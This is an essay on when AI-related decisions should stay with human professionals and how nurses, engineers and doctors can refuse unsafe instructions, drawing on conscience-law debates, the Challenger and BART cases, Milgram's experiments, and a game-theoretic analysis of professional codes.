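Rules that reserve decisions for professionals because of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. In 2020 Huq saw no reason to think that machine learning could make decisions with an ethical element in the foreseeable future. Language models now routinely discuss such decisions, and the harder question is when anyone should rely on them. A rule with no end date can remain after the reason for it has gone, especially if the professionals it protects also decide whether to keep it.

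A professional body should state in advance what result would end the reservation. If it sets only a date, it could find a new objection at every review. Suppose that serious harm follows one in 2,000 prescription renewals under ordinary care, and a board agrees to stop requiring a doctor's approval once the AI has shown that it does no worse. By the usual rule of thumb, if no serious harm occurs in *n* cases, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the board would need 6,000 renewals without serious harm. With one case of serious harm, it would need about 9,500 renewals in total.

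Reserving a decision for doctors can also prevent anyone from collecting this evidence, because the AI never decides alone. The board could have the software record its decision before the doctor sees the case, and ask independent experts to judge those decisions without knowing who made them. That would reveal many errors, though only a limited trial would show what happens to patients when no doctor is involved.

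Decisions reserved for humans for other reasons need other measurements. If the concern is a fair hearing, reviewers could plant errors in test cases and measure how many are corrected after a complaint, and how quickly. If the concern is the ability to refuse, they could give the AI improper orders, including some that appear to come from its owner. There may be no such measurement for prison sentences, and reviewers would have to ask the legislature whether the public still wants a human judge. Anthropic says its limits on Claude's independence reflect present circumstances and are to be relaxed as trust grows, but it gives no date or threshold.

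The rule should also specify what happens if nobody carries out the review. If the reservation continues by default, the profession can keep it by doing nothing, but if it lapses, software companies gain from any delay. The reservation should continue for decisions such as ending life support, where a mistake is permanent, and lapse for marking short science answers, since the exam board can re-mark the papers.

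## What happens to practitioners who refuse alone

One reason to leave some decisions with people is that people can refuse an improper instruction. Whether they do depends partly on what they stand to lose and whether anyone joins them.

### Two reasons for the same refusal

Consider a nurse on a surgical ward who normally looks after four patients. One evening the hospital's staffing software gives her six, and she refuses the assignment.

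If a practitioner refuses an assignment because she thinks it is wrong for software to decide how much care a person gets, her refusal is a conscientious objection, based on her personal moral or religious beliefs. She would refuse even if a study showed that wards using the software had fewer deaths. A colleague with the same training but different beliefs might accept the assignment.

Now suppose she has no objection to machines, but two of the six patients are just out of surgery and need checks every few minutes. She believes nobody could safely do those checks while looking after four other people. This is a professional refusal, because accepting would breach nursing standards whatever she personally believes. She would take six patients if most of them were waiting to go home, and any competent colleague could check her reasoning against the charts.

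Many people who refuse will have both professional and other reasons, so it helps to ask whether the professional reason would be enough by itself. That is hard to answer where the standard is vague. California limits a nurse on a general surgical ward to five patients, so assigning her six would be unlawful there. Most American states set no such limit. In those states the nurse would have to argue from a general duty of safe care, and her manager could reply that whether six is too many is a matter of opinion.

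### The dispute over conscience in health care

The debate about conscience in medicine mostly concerns abortion, contraception and assisted dying. The Hastings Center's *Conscience Clauses, Health Care Providers, and Parents* defines conscientious objection as refusing, because of personal beliefs, to provide a legal and medically appropriate service. Such a refusal always affects someone else's health or access to care, which is the critics' main complaint.

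In *Physicians, Not Conscripts*, Stahl and Emanuel (2017) argue that American legislators were wrong to copy conscientious objection from military service into medicine. Draftees in the Vietnam War had not chosen to fight. To be exempted as objectors, they had to oppose all wars, convince officials that they were sincere, and do alternative service or go to prison. Doctors choose their profession, yet conscience laws let them refuse particular treatments without proving their sincerity or facing any penalty. Emanuel, a bioethicist, now expects AI to do some medical tasks better without a doctor.

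Stahl and Emanuel conclude that clinicians must provide whatever the profession accepts as standard treatment. They argue that those who cannot should choose a specialty where the conflict does not arise, such as radiology, or leave the profession. They make an exception for treatments that the profession itself still disputes, such as assisted suicide, but even then the objector must inform the patient and refer them to someone else.

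*Rethinking Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (Giubilini, Schuklenk and colleagues, 2025) also argues that professionals who accept a monopoly on treatment owe eligible patients any service that meets professional standards and is in the patient's interests. If only licensed professionals may supply a treatment, a patient they refuse cannot simply buy it elsewhere. The book cites evidence that some clinicians cite conscience to hide other motives, such as dissatisfaction with their fees.

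The American Medical Association gives doctors more freedom. Opinion 1.1.7 of its code, *Physician Exercise of Conscience*, grants them "considerable latitude" to follow deeply held beliefs, on the ground that patients and the public rely on doctors having integrity. Doctors have less latitude when the patient is already in their care, faces imminent harm or cannot get the treatment elsewhere, and they must always help in an emergency.

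Daniel Sulmasy, a physician and philosopher, defends conscience claims in *Tolerance, Professional Judgment, and the Discretionary Space of the Physician* (2017). He argues that people's deepest beliefs govern what they do in public as well as how they worship, and that professions serve society better when their members have some discretion, within limits. In his view, critics often wrongly assume that religious liberty covers only belief and worship, and that a state licence obliges its holder to provide everything the profession offers.

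The critics have the stronger case where a patient has nowhere else to go. But their rule works well only if the profession's standards are right. Stahl and Emanuel acknowledge that medicine once endorsed eugenics and classified homosexuality as a disease, and they rely on debate within the profession to correct such mistakes. A doctor who refused to sterilise "unfit" patients in the 1930s was part of that correction. If the profession had made such doctors comply or leave, it would have had fewer members to point out the mistake.

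### Refusals that the critics accept

None of these arguments counts against the nurse with two patients just out of surgery, so people who disagree about abortion can still agree about her case. Giubilini and colleagues criticise refusals based on personal conscience, not on clinical judgement, and they hold that professional standards can justify a right, or even a duty, to object. Stahl and Emanuel cite the rules against doctors taking part in executions and torture, which apply regardless of the doctor's politics. The background report to the AMA's opinion also separates the two kinds of refusal. Doctors should not provide care they judge unlikely to achieve the patient's goals.

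The nurse's refusal also differs from the usual conscience case because she wants each patient to get more care than the software allows. In the usual case, such as a pharmacist refusing to supply contraception, the practitioner withholds a treatment out of disapproval. The nurse's patients may still lose out if the hospital has nobody else to send.

A nurse who objects to AI on moral grounds has a weaker position than one who objects on professional grounds. While clinicians are still debating whether to use a tool, it resembles the disputed treatments for which Stahl and Emanuel allow a limited right to step aside. If the profession accepts the tool as standard, the same reasoning would require her to use it or find other work. She could still refuse on professional grounds, because a tool that is usually right can be wrong about a particular patient.

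### Why conscience laws give little cover

Congress passed the first federal conscience clause, the Church Amendment, in 1973, after the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide. It allowed doctors, nurses and hospitals that receive federal money to refuse to perform abortions or sterilisations. According to Stahl and Emanuel, 28 states enacted similar clauses within a year. A 1996 federal law covered abortion training, and a 2005 law covered institutions that refuse to provide, pay for or refer patients for abortions. None of these clauses protects a practitioner who refuses an instruction to take six patients or follow a triage score.

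Some conscience laws are broader. Since 1974 the Church Amendment has also excused people from parts of federally funded health programmes that conflict with their religious beliefs or moral convictions. Florida has allowed clinicians to opt out of any health care service on religious, moral or ethical grounds since 2023. A nurse who believes that machines should not ration care might try to use these laws, but she would have to show that a staffing schedule counts as a health service. Enforcement is also weak. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse could not sue her hospital under the Church Amendment for allegedly forcing her to assist in an abortion.

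These laws protect the nurse with a professional reason even less, because her objection is not religious or moral. She has to rely on employment law or a union contract. Stahl and Emanuel add that conscience clauses protect only people who refuse to provide care, not those who feel bound by conscience to provide it. A nurse who wants to keep talking to a frightened caller after a target time has passed would therefore be unprotected by them.

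### What isolates the objector

When one person refuses, the work usually passes to colleagues. Suppose a surgical ward has 24 patients, and software has cut the shift from six nurses to four. If one nurse refuses and goes home, the other three have eight patients each instead of six. Her refusal makes the ward more dangerous that night, and her colleagues know why they have more work. The AMA tells doctors who follow their conscience to consider the burden on fellow professionals. This is reasonable advice, but it discourages refusal most where staffing is worst. A shared rule can succeed because if all four nurses refused, the manager would have to find more staff or move patients.

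The employer also controls much of the evidence about whether the objector is right. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, a nurse describes software that replaced ratings of patients' need as low, medium or high with a score "on a scale of one to infinity". Nurses could cite the old ratings when they asked for more staff, but they could not use the new score this way because nobody understood it.

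In *Risky Business*, a report on a survey by National Nurses United, about half the nurses said their facilities used AI to measure how much care patients need, and about two-thirds said the result did not match their own assessment. The union campaigns against such tools, and the survey does not show whether the nurses or the software were right. But 29 per cent said they could not override the software when they disagreed, so even a nurse who was right could not record a different judgement.

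Finally, objectors bear most of the consequences if they are wrong, and sometimes even if they are right. In 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* described Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An AI alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Beebe was sure that the patient's leukaemia explained the blood count behind the alert. She could override it with a doctor's approval but said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong, so she drew blood as the protocol required. Even a nurse who was 90 per cent sure that an alert was false might reasonably comply, because overriding a true alert could damage her career and nobody would blame her for following a false one.

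The University of California, which runs that hospital, has published a much more favourable account of AI in its health system. One nurse praises a sepsis model because it spares patients from a laborious protocol when they are not seriously at risk. Another nurse, at UCSF Health, says it does not make "top-down decisions" about nursing practice. Both accounts may be accurate, since a model can help most patients and still misread the blood count of someone with leukaemia.

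*AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a research director who repeatedly objected to how the hospital handled patient privacy and reviewed AI research. She alleges that one team deleted results to hide a 67 per cent error rate, and that ten whistleblower reports raised similar concerns about the same project. By her account, managers dropped her from leadership meetings, told her she was a poor "cultural fit" and eliminated her job in a layoff that affected nobody else. She applied for 15 other jobs at Mayo and got one interview.

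No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the number of reports did not help her much, perhaps because an employer can handle ten complaints one at a time more easily than a joint refusal. "Cultural fit" is also hard to disprove as a reason, since the employer defines the culture.

### The *Challenger* engineers

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the booster joints, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One manager told the vice-president for engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then approved the launch without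 asking the engineers to vote.

In 1986, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval to launch the space shuttle Challenger. No rule required an engineer's signature, so a manager in Utah signed instead and the launch went ahead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, who had warned about the joints for months, later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when a contractor would normally have to prove it was safe. They had only hours to prepare, and their evidence looked mixed because O-rings had been damaged on warm days as well as cold ones.

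The engineers would have had a stronger argument if they had included the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of about twenty warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 per cent. The engineers' employer had the data, but nobody had compiled it in time.

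After McDonald and Boisjoly testified to the commission, Thiokol demoted McDonald. Members of Congress protested, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he went on sick leave and later left the company. The case shows that even well-founded expert objections may fail when managers can approve the work without the objectors. One famous disaster cannot show how often lone objectors are right, because few people remember the engineers who objected to a launch that went well.

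### Nurses' accounts from 2026

The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports accounts from seven nurses who answer, or used to answer, calls for Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. They said that managers routinely criticised nurses or summoned them to meetings for spending more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call length affected their monthly scores. They also said that software tried to predict whether they were being unproductive, and that AI had rated their empathy and tone of voice.

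Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, one of these nurses, once stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour until the police arrived, knowing the call would raise her average call time for weeks. Another nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, but stopped herself because she feared a reprimand. Nobody had ordered the nurse to hang up, so she had no instruction to refuse, and Kaiser's records would presumably show only an efficient call.

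Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. The company says its tools have human oversight and support quality assurance, but it does not share details of its internal technology, so outsiders cannot easily resolve the conflicting accounts. Seven people also cannot represent the roughly 1,000 call-centre nurses in their union, which was about to negotiate a new contract. Sanchez, a union steward, said she had not seen anyone fired for long calls. She mainly feared that constant pressure would make nurses quit or retire early.

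In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) describe Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She asks not to work a particular shift and spends a week looking for someone who can override the AI scheduling system. She finds nobody with the power to accept a refusal, so she works the shift. Wells and Park also write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error.

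The report is advocacy as well as research. AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls the organisation's health work "action-oriented". Nobody can check a composite character's story against a staff rota. Some of the nurses in the study made a more specific complaint about Timpani, a scheduling tool used in more than 130 HCA Healthcare hospitals. They said it had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Establishing whether the software, a manager's settings or a shortage of staff was responsible would require the hospital's records.

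HCA Healthcare's own magazine describes the scheduling tool Timpani favourably. A nurse coordinator who makes schedules for a neonatal unit finds it easy to use and likes that staff can enter their preferences and pick up extra shifts. She runs a small team, and a person who makes the schedule may well have a better experience than someone who works it. The South Florida Times reported that hospitals more generally say AI makes nurses more efficient and helps with burnout and understaffing.

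HCA nurses have since tried collective action. They planned a protest in Tampa for 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir, a data and AI company, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). They claim the Palantir app is meant to cut staff. A nurse who protests with colleagues from across the country is harder to dismiss as a poor cultural fit than one who complains alone.

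### What changes when two peers refuse first

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how company affects people's willingness to refuse in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965). In his experiments, a scientist told each participant to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. When participants faced the scientist alone, 14 of 40 refused to go all the way to 450 volts.

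In the variation, two more actors posed as fellow teachers and shared the work. One quit at 150 volts, after the learner had protested strongly, and the other quit at 210. The scientist then told the real participant to carry on alone. Of the 40 participants, 36 refused before the end. Refusals rose from 35 to 90 per cent, a difference of 55 percentage points, give or take about 17, which is too large to plausibly be an accident of sampling.

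Milgram suggested that the two peers influenced the participant by showing that quitting was possible, that other people thought the shocks were wrong, and that the scientist did nothing to people who quit. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes another variation, in which someone else pressed the switch while the participant did a supporting task. Only 3 of 40 participants refused, which suggests that people object less when a colleague does the harmful part.

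A later experiment, Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009), is less encouraging. Burger stopped the procedure soon after 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy per cent of participants were ready to go further when alone, and 63 per cent when they had seen one peer refuse at 90 volts. With only 30 to 40 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. One refuser may be too few to sway others, or the peer, an actor, may have quit too early, before the learner had demanded to stop.

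People in hospitals and engineering firms probably also refuse more readily in company, but the size of the effect in Milgram's experiments does not carry over. Milgram's participants had no career at stake, could hear the learner protest, and could stop their own part in the harm by quitting. A nurse who refuses an assignment may lose her job, and someone else will probably do the work. The harm may also be harder to see, such as a slightly higher risk spread over many patients. Her colleagues will see how the hospital treats her, and may be less likely to refuse if it disciplines her.

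## How codes and professional bodies can back a refusal

A practitioner who refuses alone may lose their job without preventing anything, because a colleague can do the work instead. The philosopher Michael Davis argued in a 1991 article, *Thinking Like an Engineer*, that a code of ethics is largely a way to deal with this problem. In his view, a code is an agreement among practitioners that lets each refuse without a colleague undercutting them.

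### Davis's argument

Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, argue for codes by imagining engineering without one. Employers sometimes ask engineers to do something profitable but dangerous. Without a code, an engineer can object only as a private person, so the employer may treat the objection as a personal failing and hire somebody less troublesome. Most engineers would keep quiet, even if they wished nobody did such work.

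A code changes what an employer can expect from replacing an engineer who objects on safety grounds. If engineers generally put public safety first, the replacement will object too, and the employer gains nothing. Each engineer gives up the chance to benefit from a colleague's refusal and in return is protected when they refuse.

Davis argues in *Ethics and engineering* that people commit themselves to the profession's code when they claim to be engineers, even though many never joined a society or promised to follow its code. They benefit from the trust that other engineers have earned, so it is fair to expect the same conduct from them. By this reasoning, the Thiokol vice-president who approved the *Challenger* launch made an exception for himself that he could not have allowed other engineers.

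The argument assumes that engineers mostly follow the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that if they did not, the code would be a "dead letter" and nobody would have a professional reason to obey it. They also acknowledge that engineering societies generally do not enforce their codes. An engineer who breaks one is unlikely to face even a formal reprimand.

### Refusal as a game

Suppose several engineers believe a product is unsafe, and their employer orders them to finish it. Each can comply or refuse. The table gives invented payoffs for one of the engineers, where a more negative number means a worse outcome.

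| This engineer | If the others comply | If the others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | −2 | −2 or 0 |
| Refuses | −5 | −1 |

The worst outcome for an engineer is to refuse alone, because the engineer loses the job and the product still goes ahead. If all the engineers refuse, they have an unpleasant argument with the employer but keep their jobs. They would all prefer that to all complying, which would leave them answerable for a dangerous product.

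Much depends on what an engineer gets for complying while the others refuse. If this pays −2, breaking ranks is worse than joining the refusal, which pays −1. But if the others comply, complying is better than refusing, by −2 to −5. Each engineer therefore wants to do whatever the others do, and a shared rule may be enough because it tells them what to expect. If *p* is the chance that the others will refuse, refusing is the better choice when

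−1 × *p* − 5 × (1 − *p*) > −2

which means that *p* must be above 75 per cent. Printing a code will not create that much confidence by itself. Seeing colleagues refuse might, as it seemed to for many of Milgram's participants.

An employer might reward an engineer who complies while the others refuse, perhaps with a refuser's job, so that the engineer's payoff is 0. The engineers then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by complying whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all refused. In this case, a shared rule can sustain the refusal only if the penalty for complying is greater than 1.

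Even with a penalty of 2, a joint refusal is possible but not certain. If everyone else complies, an engineer who also complies gets −4, which is better than the −5 for refusing alone. Refusing therefore makes sense only if the chance that the others will refuse is above 50 per cent. If the penalty is above 3, refusing is better whatever the others do. These are expected penalties, so a board that catches one offender in ten would need a punishment greater than 10 for the expected penalty to exceed 1.

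A professional body could instead support the person who refuses. Help worth more than 3, such as payment of legal fees and a new job, would make refusing alone better than complying along with everyone else. But this help would not stop a colleague from taking the reward for finishing the work.

Davis's own description sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma, since he argues that without a code, engineers' self-interest would lead them to harm everyone. An unenforced code could still work if breaking it troubles engineers' consciences and hurts their reputations. Luegenbiehl and Davis mention that other engineers may shun someone who ignores the code, and that the government may bar that person from its projects. Those penalties are more likely after a famous disaster than after an ordinary unsafe decision that nobody outside the company hears about.

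### Whether a licence would help AI developers

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development*, describe the same problem among people who build AI. In their example, developers notice that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that correcting it might make it perform worse. Managers can ignore the developers' complaint and threaten to replace anyone who complains. The company's published principles give developers little protection because executives can overrule those principles.

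Strümke and colleagues want AI development to become a single licensed profession, modelled on medicine. Anyone developing medium- or high-risk systems would need a licence. National organisations would keep registers and maintain the code, and developers who behaved unethically could lose their licence. In the game, losing a licence is a penalty well above 1, provided that the behaviour is discovered. It is also a much stronger penalty than any under the Association for Computing Machinery's code, which requires computing professionals to report signs of dangerous systems but under which they risk at most their membership.

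The licence would protect a developer only if the employer could not get the work done without licensed people. Strümke and colleagues accept that defining an AI developer is difficult. A company could also move the project to a country without the rule, or give it to an AI coding agent, which has no licence to lose. In 2021 a company would probably have replaced a developer with another developer, and Davis's agreement also covers only people. For work that AI can do alone, the rule would have to bind the company as well.

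Strümke and colleagues also write that doctors can refuse unethical work "without the fear of repercussions", though they concede in a footnote that medicine's system is not foolproof. Doctors who refuse have often needed more help than their codes provide.

### The refusal clauses now in force

The content of a code matters as much as its enforcement. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that made the employer's or client's interest an engineer's first professional obligation, so an engineer could hardly have cited it when refusing a dangerous order. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, objects that relying on the codes of different engineering specialties leads to conflicting results.

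Modern codes are more alike, and most have a clause for professionals who see danger. The table compares American and British examples.

| Profession | When the duty applies | What the professional must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, US | Someone overrules their judgement and endangers life or property | Notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | The code binds only the society's members, unless a state adopts a similar rule |
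| Lawyers, US | Continuing would break the law or professional rules | Withdraw; report another lawyer's serious misconduct | Confidentiality limits reporting, and a court can order the lawyer to stay |
| Doctors, Britain | Patients may be at risk | Act promptly and raise the concern, going to a regulator if necessary | A duty to speak up does not settle who does the work |
| Nurses, Britain | Patients or the public may be at risk | Raise the concern without delay and take it higher if necessary | Managers who are not nurses do not answer to the nursing regulator |
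| Teachers, US | Conditions may harm a student's learning, health or safety | Make a "reasonable effort" to protect the student | No procedure, and nobody named to receive the complaint |

The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers* (2006) is unusual because it also requires outright refusal. Members must not sign or seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the client insists, they must notify the proper authorities and leave the project. They must serve employers and clients as "faithful agents or trustees", but their duty to protect the public takes priority.

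It is not obvious who counts as the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask whether the word covers a client's own employees, such as astronauts. In the 1991 article, Davis answers that it covers people who are vulnerable to the engineer's work because they lack the information, knowledge or time to protect themselves. A patient who does not know that software chose the nurse's workload would presumably count too.

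Junior lawyers cannot excuse a false statement to a court by saying that a partner ordered it. But Model Rule 5.2 lets them follow a supervisor's reasonable decision on an arguable question. A junior who thinks the firm should check every AI-generated contract summary would probably be safe deferring to a partner who is content to check a sample. The rule protects juniors from discipline but gives them little support if they want to refuse.

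British nurses have one of the better safeguards against retaliation. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's code forbids nurses from victimising a colleague who raises a concern, and requires nurses who manage staff to protect those who raise concerns from resulting harm. A nurse manager who punishes a refusal could therefore risk their own registration. The American Nurses Association holds that nurses may reject an assignment that puts patients at serious risk, but as an association it cannot make a hospital accept the refusal.

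In most American states, the law requires teachers to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. But if a school orders them to use grading software they consider unreliable, the National Education Association's code gives them only a general duty to protect students and no procedure for refusing.

### Promises of support

Before 1997, international declarations forbade doctors to take part in torture but did not address how to protect those who refused. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Hamburg* (1997) was meant to fill this gap. The association promised to support doctors who resist, to publicise attempts to involve them in torture and to protest internationally. It also called on national medical associations to protect their members. The declaration includes no fund, no complaints procedure and no penalty for an association that does nothing.

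Public protest still has some value. In 2022 the World Medical Association protested when Turkey jailed Şebnem Korur Fincancı, the head of the Turkish Medical Association and an expert in documenting torture. She had called for an investigation into the alleged use of chemical weapons. A court convicted her in January 2023 but released her while she appealed. Nobody knows how much the protests helped, and the conviction shows that protest can do little against a determined government.

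Three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new rail system around San Francisco, went further. Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder had doubts about its automatic train control, and Hjortsvang predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours. Their managers ignored them, so in late 1971 they went to a member of BART's board. The board voted by a large majority to back the managers, who then identified the three engineers and dismissed them in March 1972. That October, three weeks after the line opened to passengers, a control failure sent a train past the end of a station and injured several people.

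The California Society of Professional Engineers had investigated and found that the engineers were acting in the public interest. Its report led the state legislature to examine the project, but the legislature's report did not mention the dismissals. According to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, some of the society's officers then accused its local chapter of breaking the ethics code by criticising other engineers. The society rejected the charge and praised the chapter, but soon dropped out of the case, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms building BART.

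The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave the dismissed engineers more useful help. In January 1975 it filed a brief in their lawsuit as an outside adviser to the court. The IEEE argued that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten duty to protect public safety, and that an employer breaks the contract by dismissing someone for carrying out that duty. BART settled soon afterwards for a reported $75,000, about 8 per cent of the $885,000 the engineers had claimed.

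Unger explains in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* that the three engineers settled because they needed the money and had weakened their own case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind the complaint. The settlement meant that no court ruled on the institute's argument. The engineers needed one to two years to rebuild their careers.

In 1978 the IEEE set up a committee that could discipline members and support those whose employers punished them for following the code. IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers* describes both roles. The committee soon backed Virginia Edgerton in a dispute over New York's emergency call system, but then supported nobody else for about 18 years, probably because few members knew they could ask for help.

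An ethics hotline opened in August 1996 and received one or two queries a week. One engineer reported that a misplaced valve on a respirator for infants could expose them to dangerously high pressure. Another reported that a hospital team planned to cut back on testing its intensive-care software because the project was late. The hotline referred two callers to the committee, and the institute agreed to support both.

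The IEEE closed the hotline after a year because it feared lawsuits. Unger, who chaired the ethics committee and answered many of the calls, found this reason unconvincing. Accountants ran a similar hotline that took more than 7,000 calls a year and had never led to a lawsuit. A task force got a quote of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of insurance and recommended reopening the service, but the IEEE's executive committee refused. A proposed fund for engineers in trouble also stalled. The IEEE's lawyer advised asking the tax authorities whether the fund was allowed, then agreed that asking might prompt them to look into the IEEE's other activities.

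The IEEE has formally kept its committee out of ethics disputes between members and their employers since 2005, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, which Unger and other campaigners wrote in 2017. Their account is partisan, since they wanted the support restored, but they also report that the institute never published its reasons. A 2020 revision of the IEEE code forbids members to retaliate against someone who reports a violation, but it does not bind an employer that is not a member.

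In the BART case, the engineers got institutional help only after losing their jobs, and that help depended on volunteers who could later lose an internal vote. Marcus Wigan, of the Australian Computer Society's ethics committee, wrote in Information Age in 2018 that members who object suffer too much for professional societies to offer only broad statements of values. A nervous executive committee would find it harder to close a support fund that had its own money and insurance.

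### Threats of discipline

Executions are a clearer test of a penalty, because most American states with the death penalty use lethal injection, and some have sought doctors' help. The American Medical Association has long opposed doctors taking part, but its opinion alone does not put a doctor's career at risk. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, a membership body, "strongly discourages" participation in its *Statement on Physician Nonparticipation in Legally Authorized Executions* (2006).

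Since February 2010, the American Board of Anesthesiology has been able to revoke the certificate of a member who takes part in a lethal injection (*Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment*, 2014). Certification is separate from a licence, but many hospitals require it, so an anaesthesiologist who loses it could also lose most of their work. The board says it takes no position on the death penalty. The rule therefore applies equally to anaesthesiologists who support executions and those who oppose them, which makes refusing a professional matter rather than one of conscience.

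Amnesty International USA welcomed a policy with real penalties but expected little effect on executions because states could use other staff, as many have done. A penalty can stop members of a profession from doing work their colleagues refuse, but it doesn't apply to people outside the profession. Similarly, an AI company that cannot find a doctor to approve its prescriptions might try to change the law so that it no longer needs one.

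Some ethicists think the certifying board went too far. In a *Hastings Center Report* article, summarised in Medical Xpress' *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned, ethicists argue* (2011), they accept that private associations may censure or expel members over executions, but not that a certifying body should end their certification. The distinction is reasonable where the profession is divided, since a doctor can leave an association and go on working. But that also makes expulsion a weak penalty in the game.

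North Carolina's medical board for a while kept doctors from assisting in executions by threatening to discipline them. In January 2007 the board announced that doctors could attend an execution, as state law required, but would face discipline if they did anything to assist. The following month the state adopted a procedure that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner. On 6 March the prison department told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March because no doctor would risk discipline. The court cancelled the execution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

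The department sued, and in May 2009 the state's supreme court ruled four to three that the board had exceeded its authority, because its policy conflicted with the law requiring a doctor's presence. The dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could reduce the board's powers, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation*. North Carolina's medical board had been the only one in the country to make taking part in executions punishable, and American Medical News (2009) expected the ruling to discourage others. The North Carolina General Assembly has since settled the question by defining help with an execution as outside the practice of medicine. The state has executed nobody since August 2006, but mainly because of other lawsuits.

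Doctors sometimes refuse collectively even without the threat of a penalty, as a California case shows. In February 2006, two anaesthesiologists withdrew from the execution of Michael Morales hours before it was due, after learning that they might have to intervene if he was in pain. The state could not find medical staff willing to meet the court's conditions, so it postponed the execution. Few doctors stood to gain by stepping in, and a shared rule can work without a penalty in that situation.

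### When the professional body sides with the employer

A code can also make refusal harder. After the September 2001 attacks, American military and intelligence agencies used psychologists in interrogations of detainees, some of which involved torture. From 2003, the American Psychological Association's code allowed members to follow the law or a government order if they could not resolve a conflict between it and their ethics. In 2005 an association task force, most of whose voting members had military or intelligence ties, concluded that psychologists could ethically help with national security interrogations. Psychologists could therefore cite the profession's rules more easily to justify complying than to justify refusing.

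The American Psychological Association (APA) hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate after a decade of criticism by journalists and activists, which *In the Literature* (2015) recounts. In *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, which runs to 542 pages, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) concluded that APA officials had colluded with the Department of Defense to keep the association's ethical guidelines loose. Sutton (2015), in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*, adds that officials had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists. Physicians for Human Rights, in its *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report*, treats the episode as a health association's failure to uphold its own values.

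Military psychologists dispute this account. A task force report described in the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Independent Review* questions the investigation's accuracy and completeness and objects to the policies that followed. The association's governing council voted 157 to 1 in August 2015 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, and the Pentagon then restricted their role at Guantánamo Bay. An association can therefore support a refusal effectively once it decides to, though this one took ten years to do so.

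The Department of Defense employed many psychologists, much as the BART contractors employed many of the engineers in California's society. AI companies could gain similar influence by funding professional bodies or supplying the experts who draft their rules. Strümke and colleagues worry that large technology firms could shape a developers' code in this way. As simple precautions, professional bodies could publish drafters' financial interests and exclude anyone with a direct stake from the vote.

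### What a rule on unsafe AI needs

A nurse facing an unsafe assignment at eight in the evening cannot wait for a court brief or an independent review. A usable rule would give her these things in advance:

- A named trigger, such as an order to follow an AI output without time to check it, or a workload set by software that leaves no time for required observations.
- A short list of evidence to record at the time, including the software's output, the relevant facts about the patient or client, and the reason for refusing.
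- A named person to notify, who is on duty and has the power to change the decision.
- Cover for the patient or client until somebody else can safely take over.
- A promise that neither the employer nor the licensing board will discipline anyone who follows these steps in good faith, even if their judgement turns out to be wrong.

Under such a rule, the nurse with six surgical patients would record the assignment and the needs of the two just out of surgery. She would tell the duty manager that she could not do their checks safely, and would keep looking after all six until the manager found more staff or moved someone. Lawyers already have a similar duty. When they withdraw from a case, they must give the client reasonable notice and hand over the papers, and they may need the court's permission.

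The trigger is the hardest part to write. "Unsafe use of AI" is so broad that a manager could dispute every refusal, while a list of banned products would soon be out of date. A trigger based on what the professional cannot do, such as see the original scan or override an alert, would last longer and be easier to prove. It would also cover the nurses in the union survey who could not override software when they disagreed with it.

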